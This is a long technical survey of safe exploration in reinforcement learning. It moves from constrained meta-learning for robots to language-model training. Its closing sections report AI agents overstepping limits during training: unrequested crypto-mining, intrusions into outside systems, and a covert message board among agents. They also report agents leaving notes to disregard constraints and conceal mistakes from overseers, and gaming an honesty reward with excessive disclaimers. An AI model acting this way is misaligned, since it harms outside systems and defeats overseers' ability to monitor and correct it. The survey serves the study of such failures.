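| Frozen Lake | About as good as Meta-SRL | Slower than Meta-SRL to gain reward and reduce violations |
| Acrobot | About as good as Meta-SRL | High reward, but did not satisfy both constraints |
| Half-Cheetah | High reward and low cost | High reward, but over the limit after ten updates |
| Humanoid | Low reward | Within the limit, but low reward |

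Pretraining on one task was enough when the next task was similar. This fits the KL bound from the section on meta-learning, since the old policy is then already close to the best one for the new task. On dissimilar Acrobot and Half-Cheetah tasks, the pretrained policy still performed well but violated the safety constraints. The Meta-SRL start earned high rewards and soon reached zero violations in both cases.

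The Humanoid results are harder to interpret. Khattar and colleagues give the same range of walking directions for the similar and dissimilar tasks, so the two tests may not have differed as intended. They also say that the pretrained start performs well on similar tasks, but two sentences later they say that it fails to learn to earn reward.

Meta-SRL chooses CRPO's step size for each task as well as the starting policy, so some of its advantage may come from better step sizes, which a pretrained policy could use too. The pretrained policy had also learned from only one task, while Meta-SRL learned from 10 to 250.

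The averaged starts give some evidence that experience with more tasks isn't enough by itself. The running average performed about as well as Meta-SRL on similar Frozen Lake and Acrobot tasks but did poorly on dissimilar ones. The average computed all at once did poorly even on similar tasks, possibly because the policies interfered with one another.

Fine-tuning was also very short, with eight updates of five episodes each in Frozen Lake and five updates in Acrobot. These results show which start was better early on, when spikes matter most, but not whether the other starts would have become safe soon after.

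### Transfer from an unconstrained policy

Tomilin and colleagues tested earlier training on the hardest level of four CRAX tasks. They compared three ways of using the same total number of training steps:

- With direct training, a constrained algorithm trained from scratch on the hardest level.
- With a curriculum, it trained on the easy, medium and hard levels in turn, for a third of the steps each.
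- With transfer, ordinary PPO trained on the hardest level for half of the steps without any constraint. A constrained algorithm then continued from that policy.

The results differed by task. The last column shows PPO's cost at the end of a full run on the hardest level, which roughly indicates how unsafe the transferred policies were. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | Curriculum compared with direct training | Transfer compared with direct training | Cost of PPO |
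|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | No improvement | No improvement | 193 |
| Reacher Reach | Better for all methods except PPOPID | All methods except FOCOPS ended over the limit | 106 |
| Humanoid Height | Better | No benefit | 54 |
| Walker Pathway | Better | Better | 37 |

Transfer helped only on Walker Pathway, where the unconstrained policy was closest to the cost limit. Direct training had also been too cautious there. PPOLag, for example, ended with a cost of 14.8, which left room for more risk, and earned less than a fifth of PPO's reward. The transferred agents made better use of the allowed cost. On Reacher Reach, the constrained algorithms had to undo much more unsafe behaviour, and most of them failed even with half of the training budget.

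The curriculum helped on three of the four tasks. This suggests that training on easier versions of a task under a constraint prepares an agent better than training on the task itself without one. But the curriculum agents spent twice as long under a constraint as the transferred agents (all of their training steps rather than half), which may explain part of the difference.

Tomilin and colleagues judge these agents by their final policies, so the experiment mainly tests whether earlier training leads to a better final result. An agent could have finished within the cost limit even if its cost spiked at the start of the constrained phase. Such a spike seems likely after transfer, because the policy was first trained with PPO, which ignores cost, and PPOLag's multiplier starts at zero.

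### How far to trust these results

Ordinary pretraining has an inconsistent record in other studies too. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained policies in the ordinary way, cost was lower than from a random start on BallCircle but far higher on HalfCheetah. Yang, Simão and colleagues found no safety benefit from pretraining CPO and a Lagrangian method in Safety Gym. Pretraining can reduce cost, but a developer can't count on it to prevent a spike.

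Less evidence supports meta-learned starts. The C-MAML averages may also mask very poor results on some tasks, since the cost on layout 233 reached six times the limit.

Another weakness is that Daaboul and colleagues averaged over only three runs. On CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean with three runs, compared with 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the one from 20 runs. The exact figures won't carry over to other environments, but three runs are too few to detect modest differences.

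In *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, Cho and Sun (2023) test their method on tasks that differ from the training tasks. The method, Meta-CPO, uses CPO in both the inner and outer loops. In one environment, a car had to circle among 3 to 7 hazards during meta-training and 7 to 12 in the test, and the cost limit dropped from 10 to 5. Meta-CPO adapted to the stricter limit, while ordinary CPO was unstable.

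This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting policy. To keep the computation manageable, Cho and Sun replaced CPO's limit on KL divergence with a limit on how far the network's parameters could move, so Meta-CPO updates its policy differently from standard CPO. The study also had only three repetitions and did not include a starting policy pretrained in the ordinary way.

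Li and colleagues, whose own safety critic tracks the robot's belief about its task, left Meta-SRL, Meta-CPO and Xu and Zhu's method out of their experiments because they could not get satisfactory performance from them with the amount of interaction they had allowed. They suggest that these methods may need too much data. The tasks differed from those in the original experiments and the paper gives no scores for the omitted methods, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the published advantages may depend on a favourable setting.

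### An experiment that could settle the question

The most important missing comparison is between C-MAML and a policy pretrained under the cost limit on all the training tasks for the same number of simulated steps. Any advantage of the meta-learned start would then come from taking later updates into account during training, not from seeing more layouts or more costs. The experiment should also include a random start and an unconstrained MAML start.

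A comparison would need to use the same fine-tuning algorithm and step size for every start. One version could transfer only the policy, and another could also transfer the cost critic and multiplier. If a pretrained policy were safe only in the second version, the cost spike in the first would come from the untrained critic or the low multiplier, not the policy.

The test tasks should be ones that none of the starting policies has trained on. Some should have hazards that a robot can hit by moving randomly, and others should become dangerous only as the robot gains skill, such as running under a speed limit. A random starting policy has a high initial cost on the first type of task and a low one on the second, so testing only one type could predetermine the result.

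Each robot should train until it reaches a set reward or a maximum number of iterations. For every task, the researchers would report the cost of the first batch, the largest cost and the sum of overshoots. They would repeat both the earlier training and the fine-tuning at least ten times. If a start reached the target reward in fewer iterations, the earlier training would have made learning faster, but it would have made learning safer only if the overshoot per iteration was also lower. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's stricter definition of safe exploration, every policy used on the new task would have to stay within the limit.

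## How far a starting policy's safety carries to a new task

A robot that has never hit anything on its training tasks can still be dangerous on a new one. Whether its policy stays safe depends on what the tasks have in common, especially whether any single policy would be safe on all of them. Most methods for preparing a safe starting policy assume that such a policy exists.

### A policy that is safe on every task

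Ni and Kamgarpour call this assumption the *simultaneous Slater condition*. Write J_c,i(π) for the expected cost of policy π on task i. The condition holds if there is a policy π and a margin ξ greater than zero such that

J_c,i(π) ≤ d − ξ for every task i

The simultaneous Slater condition requires a single policy to stay at least ξ below the cost limit on every task. The ordinary Slater condition, a standard assumption in constrained optimisation, only requires each task to have its own such policy. Xu and Zhu also rely on the simultaneous version. SOOPER makes a similar assumption about its prior policy, but across possible models of one robot rather than across tasks.

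There may be no single policy that is safe on every task, even if each task has a policy with no cost. Suppose a robot has to leave a room through one of two doors, and a hazard with a cost of 100 is behind the left door in task A and the right door in task B. The robot can't tell which task it faces, and the cost limit is 25. If its policy chooses the left door with probability p, its expected cost is 100p in task A and 100(1 − p) in task B. These add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more, which is over the limit.

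Either of two small changes to the example restores the condition. If the robot is allowed to stay in the room, a policy that never leaves incurs no cost in either task, so ξ is 25. But that policy is useless, and an aircraft has no equivalent of staying in the room. If instead a sign marks the dangerous door, a policy that uses the sign is safe in both tasks and completes them.

The two tasks already have the same cost and limit, so requiring this of all tasks, as C-MAML does, wouldn't restore the condition. It helps if the robot can sense the hazard, as Daaboul and colleagues' simulated robot could with lidar, but lidar wouldn't detect a slippery floor or a weak joint.

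### When tasks have little in common

Khattar and colleagues measure something different: how close the best policies for the tasks are to one shared starting policy. Their measure of *task similarity* is

D² = min over φ of the average over tasks of KL(π*_t ‖ φ)

where π*_t is the best policy for task t that meets the constraints, and φ is a possible starting policy. Despite the name, a smaller D² means that the tasks are more alike. If they all have the same best policy, D² is zero.

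In the simplest version of their result, the learner finds out the best policy after each task. With T tasks and M steps of CRPO on each, the average violation of the returned policies is at most a constant times

√((log T)/T + D²) / √M

Training on more tasks shrinks the first term under the root but not D². If D² is large, only more steps on each new task can lower the bound, and halving it takes four times as many steps.

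The two-door example shows how large D² can get. The best shared starting policy chooses each door as often as that door is correct. The table compares its bound after a very large number of training tasks with the bound for an untrained policy, which chooses each door half the time.

| Share of tasks with the hazard on the left | D² | Bound relative to an untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.28 |
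| 90% | 0.325 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 |

In the last row, earlier training doesn't improve the bound at all, because the best shared start is the same as an untrained policy.

A small D² doesn't make the shared start safe on every task. In the first row, the start chooses the right-hand door 99 per cent of the time, so its expected cost is 1 on most tasks and 99 on the rare task with the hazard on the right. The average is about 2, well within the limit of 25, so a constraint on average cost, such as C-MAML's, would be satisfied even though the start is unsafe on the rare task. Conversely, if the robot may stay in the room, a policy that is safe on every task exists even when D² is at its highest.

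When tasks change gradually, a single fixed start is the wrong comparison. Khattar and colleagues also give a bound relative to a sequence of starts that changes with the tasks. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) treats the choice of start as a separate decision problem, in which the current task is the state and the start for the next task is the action. This could help if the hazard stays on the left for a hundred tasks and then moves to the right, but not if it changes sides at random.

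### One safe policy and a set of candidates

Because a policy that is safe on every task is often very cautious, Ni and Kamgarpour prepare one such policy along with many less cautious ones, and work out on the new task which of these to use. The training phase has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a large sample of tasks in a simulator.
2. It picks a smaller *covering set*, so that nearly every sampled task is within a distance ε of some member. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting states or responses to actions.
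3. For each task in the covering set, it trains a near-optimal policy and records that policy's reward and cost. These policies are the candidates.
4. It trains one policy, π_s, that is safe on the whole covering set with margin ξ. One way to do this is to keep improving the policy on whichever task it currently violates most.

On the new task, the algorithm starts with π_s and selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward. It then runs a *mixture* of the two. At the start of each episode, it picks the candidate with probability α and π_s otherwise, and uses that choice for the whole episode. If the average reward or cost differs from the prediction by more than chance and small differences between tasks would explain, the algorithm discards the candidate, returns to π_s and selects the next candidate. If the predictions hold for long enough, it raises α.

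The mixture is safe because its expected cost is a weighted average. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100. Suppose the limit is 25 and π_s has a cost of 5. Even a candidate with a cost of 100 could run in a fifth of the episodes, since the expected cost would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. Ni and Kamgarpour's formula is more conservative and sets the first nonzero α at about 9 per cent, ignoring a small correction for differences between tasks. Each later increase multiplies the odds of picking the candidate by 1.5, so α passes one half after six more increases and reaches about 90 per cent after eleven.

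The wait between increases can be long. In this example, with 100,000 episodes planned and δ = 0.001, the algorithm would run π_s alone for almost 16,000 episodes before it tried a candidate. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the predicted safety margin, so halving the margin from 20 to 10 would make the wait four times as long.

A mixture can satisfy the definition of safe exploration even if some episodes are unsafe. At α = 9 per cent, about one episode in eleven uses a candidate that may be far over the limit on this task. If an unsafe candidate could kill someone in a single episode, the mixture is a poor safeguard.

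### What the guarantee costs

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the algorithm runs on the new task has an expected cost within the limit. The chance of failure is at most 26δ + 9δ·ln C, where C is the number of tasks needed to cover all but a share δ of the task distribution. If C is 10, a 95 per cent guarantee requires δ to be about 0.00107. The training phase then starts with a sample of ln²(δ)/δ² tasks, or about 41 million, which only a fast simulator could provide.

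The number of samples needed from the new task is, up to constants and logarithms,

C / (ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

Here ε is how far the final policy's reward may fall below the best reward, and C is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution at a radius of ξε(1 − γ)³. The best earlier method with the same kind of safety guarantee but no training phase needs about |S|²|A| / (ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶) samples for |S| states and |A| actions.

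Earlier training therefore helps if C is small compared with |S|²|A|/(1 − γ), the earlier method's figure. For a grid of 49 squares with four actions, γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that figure is about 96,000 and the covering radius is 0.0001. If the tasks differ in one number between 0 and 1, and the difference in that number is the distance between them, about 5,000 tasks cover the whole range. Earlier training then cuts the samples needed by a factor of about 19. If the tasks differ in two such numbers, covering them takes 25 million tasks and the advantage disappears.

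No algorithm can remove this dependence in general. Ni and Kamgarpour construct a family of tasks that are identical except for one transition probability, hidden in one of many branches. Any learner has to check the branches, and the number of samples it needs matches the formula above up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound applies even to a learner that can test any action in any state and violate the constraints freely, as long as its final policy is safe and near-optimal. On the hardest families of tasks, exploring safely therefore takes hardly more samples than exploring while ignoring the constraints.

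Staying safe sacrifices some reward during learning. Ni and Kamgarpour also analyse a version that runs the candidates directly, without mixing in π_s. The main term in its bound on lost reward is ξ(1 − γ) times the safe version's. With γ = 0.99 and a margin ξ of 20, the safe version's term is five times as large. But the bound on the unmixed version's total violation grows at least with the square root of the number of episodes.

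### A test in a noisy grid

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 1.5 on discounted cost. The agent had to reach a goal, and each step into a hazard in the third or fifth column incurred a cost of 10. The agent sometimes moved in a random direction instead of the one it chose, and the tasks differed only in how often this happened. When random moves were rare, the best route ran between the hazards along the fourth column, but when they were more frequent, the longer route around the edge was better.

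Four methods started from the same safe policy on ten new tasks: the new method, Xu and Zhu's, and two that had no training phase. All four stayed within the limit throughout, and the new method lost about 50 per cent less reward than the best of the others while it learned.

The test shows that the candidates sped up learning, but every method was already safe, so it can't show that they made learning safer. It was also an easy case for the simultaneous Slater condition, because a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at every lower one. The researchers could therefore obtain π_s by solving only the hardest task, whereas the two-door problem has no task that is hardest in this sense.

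### Finding out which task it is

A robot that doesn't know which task it faces can sometimes find out before it does anything risky. Li and colleagues, whose safety critic takes account of the robot's belief about its task, define the safety of an action as

the sum over tasks z of b(z) · P(no violation ever | task z)

where b(z) is the probability the robot gives to task z. The second factor assumes that the robot takes the action and then follows a given policy. After each step, the robot updates b by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

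Suppose the robot in the two-door room has to leave eventually but can first look through a window, and each look identifies the dangerous door correctly 90 per cent of the time. Before looking, either door has a safety of 0.5. After one look, the door that seems safe has a safety of 0.9. After two independent looks that agree, its safety is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the robot may take only actions with a safety of at least 0.95, it can leave once two looks agree. No fixed choice of door is safe on both tasks, but a policy that remembers what it saw can be, provided it has something safe to do while it gathers evidence.

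The sum, like an average cost, can hide the danger of an action in a rare task. An action that is fatal in one task and harmless in all others has a safety of 0.99 if the robot gives the fatal task a probability of 1 per cent. There may also be no action that reaches the threshold. If the proposed action is below the threshold, the robot instead takes the action ranked highest by a second policy trained only for safety.

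Exact beliefs take too much computation, so Li and colleagues trained a network to summarise the robot's recent experience instead. They tested the method on a simulated running robot, with three repetitions. In one environment the robot had to run forwards or backwards, and in the other it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3, with a speed limit of 1.5. An ordinary meta-learning method often broke the speed limits. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to it reduced the violations but left them well above zero. Li and colleagues' method kept them near zero and earned competitive rewards.

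The speed limit was the same for every task in each environment. The robot had to identify the task to know how fast or in which direction to run, but not to know what was safe, so the results support the safety filter more than the idea that safety should depend on the robot's belief about the task.

*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tests the harder case, in which tasks have the same reward but different costs. Its method, COSTA, learns from recordings of several tasks. A network turns a stretch of experience into a short code for the task, and the policy takes this code as input.

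Such a network can easily learn to identify tasks by the wrong clue. If the safe route bends left in one task and right in another, the network may rely on the route in the recordings and ignore the costs. That fails on a new task, where the robot hasn't yet learned which route to take. COSTA therefore also trains the network on altered recordings. In some, it keeps the route but replaces the costs with those of another task, and trains the network to give the altered recording a different code from the original. In others, it combines different routes with the costs of the same task, and trains the network to give these recordings similar codes.

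Two of the six environments show why identifying the task matters. In AntDir, a four-legged robot must move right, and each of three tasks has its own safe zone, which overlaps with the others only in small, disconnected patches. In CheetahVel, the robot must run fast under a speed limit that differs between tasks, so keeping to the lowest limit is safe on all of them. FOCAL, an earlier method, also gives each task a code but doesn't train on altered costs. Costs in the table are multiples of the cost limit.

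| Method | AntDir cost | AntDir reward | CheetahVel cost | CheetahVel reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 2.59 | 1,529 | 1.73 | 136 |
| FOCAL | 4.00 | 1,010 | 0.17 | 137 |
| FOCAL, told which task it faces | 0.44 | 1,103 | 0.40 | 245 |
| COSTA | 0.40 | 1,071 | 0.84 | 348 |

FOCAL was safe on AntDir when it was given the task but reached four times the limit when it had to infer the task, so its violations there came from mistaking one task for another. On CheetahVel, where one policy can be safe on every task, the same weakness lowered its reward but didn't make it unsafe. Training can still miss such a policy. Two other methods exceeded the limit on CheetahVel, and so did the single policy for all tasks, although its results varied a lot between runs.

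COSTA also risks incurring safety costs while it identifies a task. It tries out behaviours suited to each of the training tasks, up to ten for each, and ends an episode once its cost passes a threshold at or slightly above the limit. With three tasks, this could take 30 trial episodes, many of them using behaviour meant for a different task. Guan and colleagues report the costs incurred after this search but not those incurred during it.

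### Violations moved into earlier training

All these methods learn about danger somewhere, but Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee does not count violations in the simulator. If the earlier training ran on physical machines, its violations would count toward the total. Suppose it causes 50,000 violations and reduces the number in each new task from 500 to 100. Each new task then has 400 fewer violations, so the earlier training reduces total harm only after 125 new tasks. If the earlier training takes place in a harmless simulator, it reduces total harm from the first new task. Using existing recordings, such as those COSTA needs, causes no new harm, but collecting new ones for a new kind of machine might.

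Daaboul and colleagues argue that an agent should avoid endangering itself or its surroundings during meta-learning as well as afterwards, and that the literature has largely overlooked this. C-MAML therefore applies cost limits throughout meta-training. But its starting policy and cost critic both begin with random parameters, so it can't guarantee that its first batches are safe. On physical robots, the early cost spike could occur during meta-training instead of on the new task.

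Training the starting policy π_s in a simulator keeps violations from doing real harm, but its safety then depends on the range of conditions the simulator covers. Ni and Kamgarpour's proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and they leave other cases to future work. If the simulator varies floor friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and the real floor's friction is 0.2, the guarantee doesn't apply, and π_s may be unsafe from the first episode.

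## Whether a more capable starting policy explores more safely

A more capable starting policy might recognise dangers that it did not encounter in simulation. But greater capability also makes new kinds of harm possible. For example, a robot may be able to break a speed limit only after it has learned to run. A capable policy also explores in pursuit of goals, so its safety depends partly on which goals it has learned.

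### Random and learned exploration

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the agent is safe without the random actions, a designer can estimate the cost of exploration from the environment alone. Suppose ε is 0.01, an episode has 1,000 steps, and one random action in 50 knocks something over at a cost of 5. The agent then takes about 10 random actions per episode, which add about 10 × 0.02 × 5 = 1 to the episode's cost. If that is too much, the designer can lower ε or remove objects the agent could knock over.

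PPO and similar algorithms make exploration part of what the network learns. They usually add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Another method, random network distillation, gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It set a record on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for requiring a lot of exploration.

With learned exploration, a single network both explores and pursues reward. Some researchers argue that this removes the guarantee that random exploration had, because the designer can no longer start from a policy known to be safe and add the expected cost of some random steps.

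One objection is that the guarantee was always weak, because an ε-greedy robot can still step off a ledge. Defenders of the argument accept this and claim only that random exploration is safe on average if the environment is safe on average.

### Exploring across episodes and within them

A more serious objection is that the argument conflates two kinds of exploration. In *across-episode exploration*, the training algorithm collects runs from different parts of the environment to find out where the reward is. People design that algorithm, and the policy doesn't evaluate whether the information is worth collecting. Entropy bonuses and the ε-greedy rule are both examples.

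In *within-episode exploration*, the policy investigates its current task to do better in the same episode. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on games with randomised settings and so learned to go and check the health of a monster called Roshan.

Ordinary training rewards exploration that helps within the same episode, such as looking through the window in the two-door room. It does not reward a policy for driving into a hazard so that later policies can learn to avoid it. Designers have to encourage this across-episode exploration separately, which can reduce the reward in the current episode. For example, a self-driving car might crash to provide more crash data for training. On this view, safe exploration research aims to make across-episode exploration less damaging.

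Critics reply that this is just the usual aim of preventing accidents. Shields and human supervisors, for example, use people's knowledge to keep the agent from acting unsafely, whatever goal it is pursuing.

Defenders of the original argument reply to critics that "accident" has more than one meaning. Engineers call any unintended failure an accident, even when the agent is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. If an accident is instead a failure by the agent's own standards, preventing accidents just means making the agent more capable. The defenders concede that they should have separated the two kinds of exploration more clearly, and that some of the problems that worry them fall outside the field's definition of safe exploration.

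The boundary is also less clear when an agent keeps learning without resets, because the same action can then serve both the current task and later training. Exploration can still be classified by whether training rewards the policy for it or the algorithm imposes it from outside.

A meta-learned policy that adapts in context, as SCARED's does, explores within episodes using habits from earlier tasks. Suppose a robot trained in rooms where bumping into an object incurred a low cost and showed whether the object would move. In a room full of glassware, it might bump into things in every episode until its record of costs, or further training, changed the habit. The designer can't reduce this exploration the way one lowers ε, because no separate setting controls it.

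A low cost in the first batch is weak evidence that a policy explores safely if the robot encountered nothing unfamiliar in that batch. A better test would place new and fragile objects in the robot's path and record how it finds out what they are.

### Exploring for skill and exploring for the right goal

Suppose an agent trains in small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. The designers want it to reach the exit, but it learns to look for green arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploring helps the agent find the arrow. This is *capability exploration*, because it makes the agent better at pursuing the goal it already has.

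*Objective exploration* would mean trying both the arrow and the exit to find out which one the designers wanted. An agent with the fixed goal of finding arrows has no reason to do this, since the answer wouldn't help it find them. Better exploration could therefore make the agent more effective in new surroundings without correcting its goal, which is what most worries the people who make this argument.

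Critics answer that an agent that was uncertain about its goal would have a reason to explore it. The agent could weigh the value of finding out against the drawbacks, and ask a person when asking has fewer drawbacks than trying. This works in principle, but it isn't clear how to choose the right range of possible goals, or how to check that a trained network has this kind of uncertainty. A partial solution is to show people hypothetical runs, including ones whose reward is especially uncertain, and train the agent on their judgements. The agent can then learn about some traps and goals without acting.

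The critics also hold that accidents and bad aims are nearly unrelated problems and shouldn't share a name. This seems right for most of the methods in earlier sections. A limit on collisions works whatever goal the agent pursues, because the cost function defines the harm. But the agent in the maze could walk to the wrong place at zero cost, as long as it didn't touch a wall.

Low costs are also weak evidence of why a policy behaves well. One robot might avoid glassware because its policy treats breakage as bad, and another because a supervisor is in the room. If the supervisor is always there during training, both robots earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either policy. The robots could behave very differently once the supervisor leaves.

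All these arguments rest largely on thought experiments. Language models provide some real cases, because their reinforcement learning starts from unusually capable policies.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting policy

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more probable. The model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible response to a request. If the model works as an *agent*, its actions also include running programs and using other software.

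A common safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π_ref. Training then solves

maximise over π: E[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(a) is the reward for response a and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this penalty is the main lever in practice against over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps improving while its behaviour gets worse. The lecture's clearest example is a model that learns to agree with users because the preference data favours supportive answers over accurate ones.

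The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results.

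Suppose the starting policy takes a harmful action with probability 0.001, and that action earns 5β more reward than any alternative. Training multiplies the odds of 1 to 999 by e⁵, or about 148, so the probability rises to about 0.13. This increase incurs a penalty of 0.51β but raises expected reward by 0.64β, so the penalty doesn't prevent it.

| Extra reward for the harmful action | Final probability from a start of 0.001 | Final probability from a start of 0.00001 |
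|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 2β | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 5β | 0.13 | 0.0015 |
| 7β | 0.52 | 0.011 |
| 10β | 0.96 | 0.18 |

A safer starting policy helps, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. The choice of β matters just as much. If a developer halves β, the same advantage goes from 5β to 10β, and the final probability rises from 0.13 to 0.96.

The formula also shows why greater capability can make exploration either more or less safe. A model without the skill to break into a computer will almost never succeed, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. A more capable model might succeed once in a thousand attempts, which is enough for training to reinforce the behavior. But if earlier training has also taught the capable model to avoid such actions, their starting probability could be lower than in a weaker model.

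Researchers who study cheating sometimes deliberately raise the probability that a model cheats at the start of reinforcement learning. In one case, they trained a model on 99 per cent ordinary documents and 1 per cent synthetic documents describing loopholes in its later training tasks. They wanted the model to try the loopholes occasionally, so that reward could reinforce those attempts. The model cheated less than 1 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning began.

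The KL penalty can't prevent harm before the first update. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, a first batch of 10,000 attempts would include about ten harmful ones.

Unlike a cost limit, the penalty also treats harmless and dangerous new behaviour alike. A developer could add a cost c with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which changes the optimum to π ∝ π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β). If the harmful action has a cost of 1 and the alternatives have none, λ = 5β would keep its probability at 0.001. But this works only if the cost function assigns a cost to the harmful action, and a capable agent may find one that nobody thought to include.

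### Unsanctioned actions during training

Alibaba's ROME, a language-model agent for software and other multi-step tasks, took unsafe actions during training. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and signs of cryptocurrency mining. Alibaba's team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

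The team confirmed from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself. In one case it opened a remote connection to an outside machine, and it also diverted processors from training to mining. These actions were neither requested nor needed for the tasks. In response, the team built tasks with hidden security pitfalls, along with example runs that avoided them, for later training.

The incident shows that an agent can leave its permitted environment during training, and that people can at first mistake this for an ordinary security problem. It doesn't show that reward made the behaviour more common. Matching alerts to episodes identifies who acted, but to establish the effect of training, researchers need to know how often such actions occurred over time.

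OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This did not happen during training, but OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs that had begun in May and June.

In one early case, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required online files it wasn't permitted to access. It tried to get internet access through a shared software server and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Agents found such notes and added their own, so the server gradually became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

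OpenAI later used automated monitors to search the written reasoning and actions from millions of runs. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, but severe forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

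Some of the probing earned reward. One agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it, which also earned reward. Under the KL formula, training should make such actions more common. However, the agents may also have become more skilled during the run, which could explain part of the increase.

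OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from legitimate teamwork training, in which agents shared work through an official tool. If so, a skill that was useful in one kind of task became harmful in another, as with the robot that bumps into glassware. Teaching the agents more skills would not necessarily have corrected this.

The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's own investigation. METR and Redwood Research (2026), which study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to examine the incident independently. Their review focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents.

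The July tests also suggest that persistence, which makes an agent more capable, can make it less safe. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. The 898 test tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An agent that gave up sooner would have solved fewer hard problems but also had less time to look for a way out.

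But capability alone doesn't determine how an agent explores. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold, with no change in their underlying abilities, when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. During the incident, some agents read the message board and declined to take part.

Other cases from training look less like accidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a training run in which an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model left notes for its own later work, telling it to disregard its usual constraints and not to be subservient to people. OpenAI counted 27 cases, which one of its researchers called relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. Agents also left notes about concealing mistakes from the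 person overseeing them during the training of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A cost function that counted only damage to other systems would not have counted either kind of note.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning. It is also training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. The KL penalty formula shows how this training could help. Suppose the starting policy stops safely with probability 0.1, and stopping earns the same extra reward of 5β as the harmful action. The harmful action's final probability is then about 0.009 instead of 0.13, because most of the increase in probability goes to stopping.

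Agents can also learn to exploit rewards for good conduct. *CheatBench* (2026) describes a training run at Anthropic in which agents learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They also began to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. Anthropic rolled back the run.
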